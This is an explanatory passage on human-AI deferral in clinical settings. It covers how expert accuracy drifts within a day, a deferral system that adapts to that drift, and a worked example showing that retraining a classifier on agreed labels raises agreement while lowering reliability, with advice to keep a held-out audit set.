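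An expert's accuracy also changes, sometimes within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also identifies nine annotators of ordinary photographs whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. A likelihood ratio averaged over the whole day would overstate the strength of a tired expert's agreement, so a clinic should record the time of each judgment and compare audit results by time of day.

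Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over time and adjusts to the expert's recent results. In tests with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three of those annotators, the system was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than one that did not account for time. Most of this gain came from learning the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 points, though feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy fell unexpectedly.

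Their system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert recovers, so they suggest deferring occasionally to check. Under a consensus rule, random audits of agreed cases serve the same purpose.

### Retraining on agreed labels

Retraining a classifier on the labels it and the expert agree on reinforces their shared mistakes, as happens with language models, and the result can look like an improvement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lesions are an unusual kind of melanoma that the expert always calls benign and the classifier recognises half the time. On the other 900, the expert is right 90% of the time, the classifier is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The clinic discards the cases where they disagree, so every unusual melanoma in the new training data is labelled "benign".

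After retraining, the classifier labels all 100 as benign. Suppose the extra data also increase the number of ordinary lesions it gets right from 720 to 770.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Coverage | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Both wrong, per 1,000 | 68 | 113 |
| Accuracy given agreement | 90.5% | 86.0% |

The new version of the classifier is no more accurate, but it agrees with the expert more often, and the answers they agree on are less reliable. If the clinic also tested the new version on agreed labels, it would count the classifier's new mistakes as correct answers.

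To avoid this, the clinic can keep a set of cases with reference answers and blind expert judgments, and never use them for training. Because the expert's answers don't depend on the classifier, the clinic can run each new version on these cases, reuse the expert's answers, and fill in a new table of four outcomes the same day. The set will go out of date as cameras, patients and experts change, so the clinic should keep adding newly audited cases.
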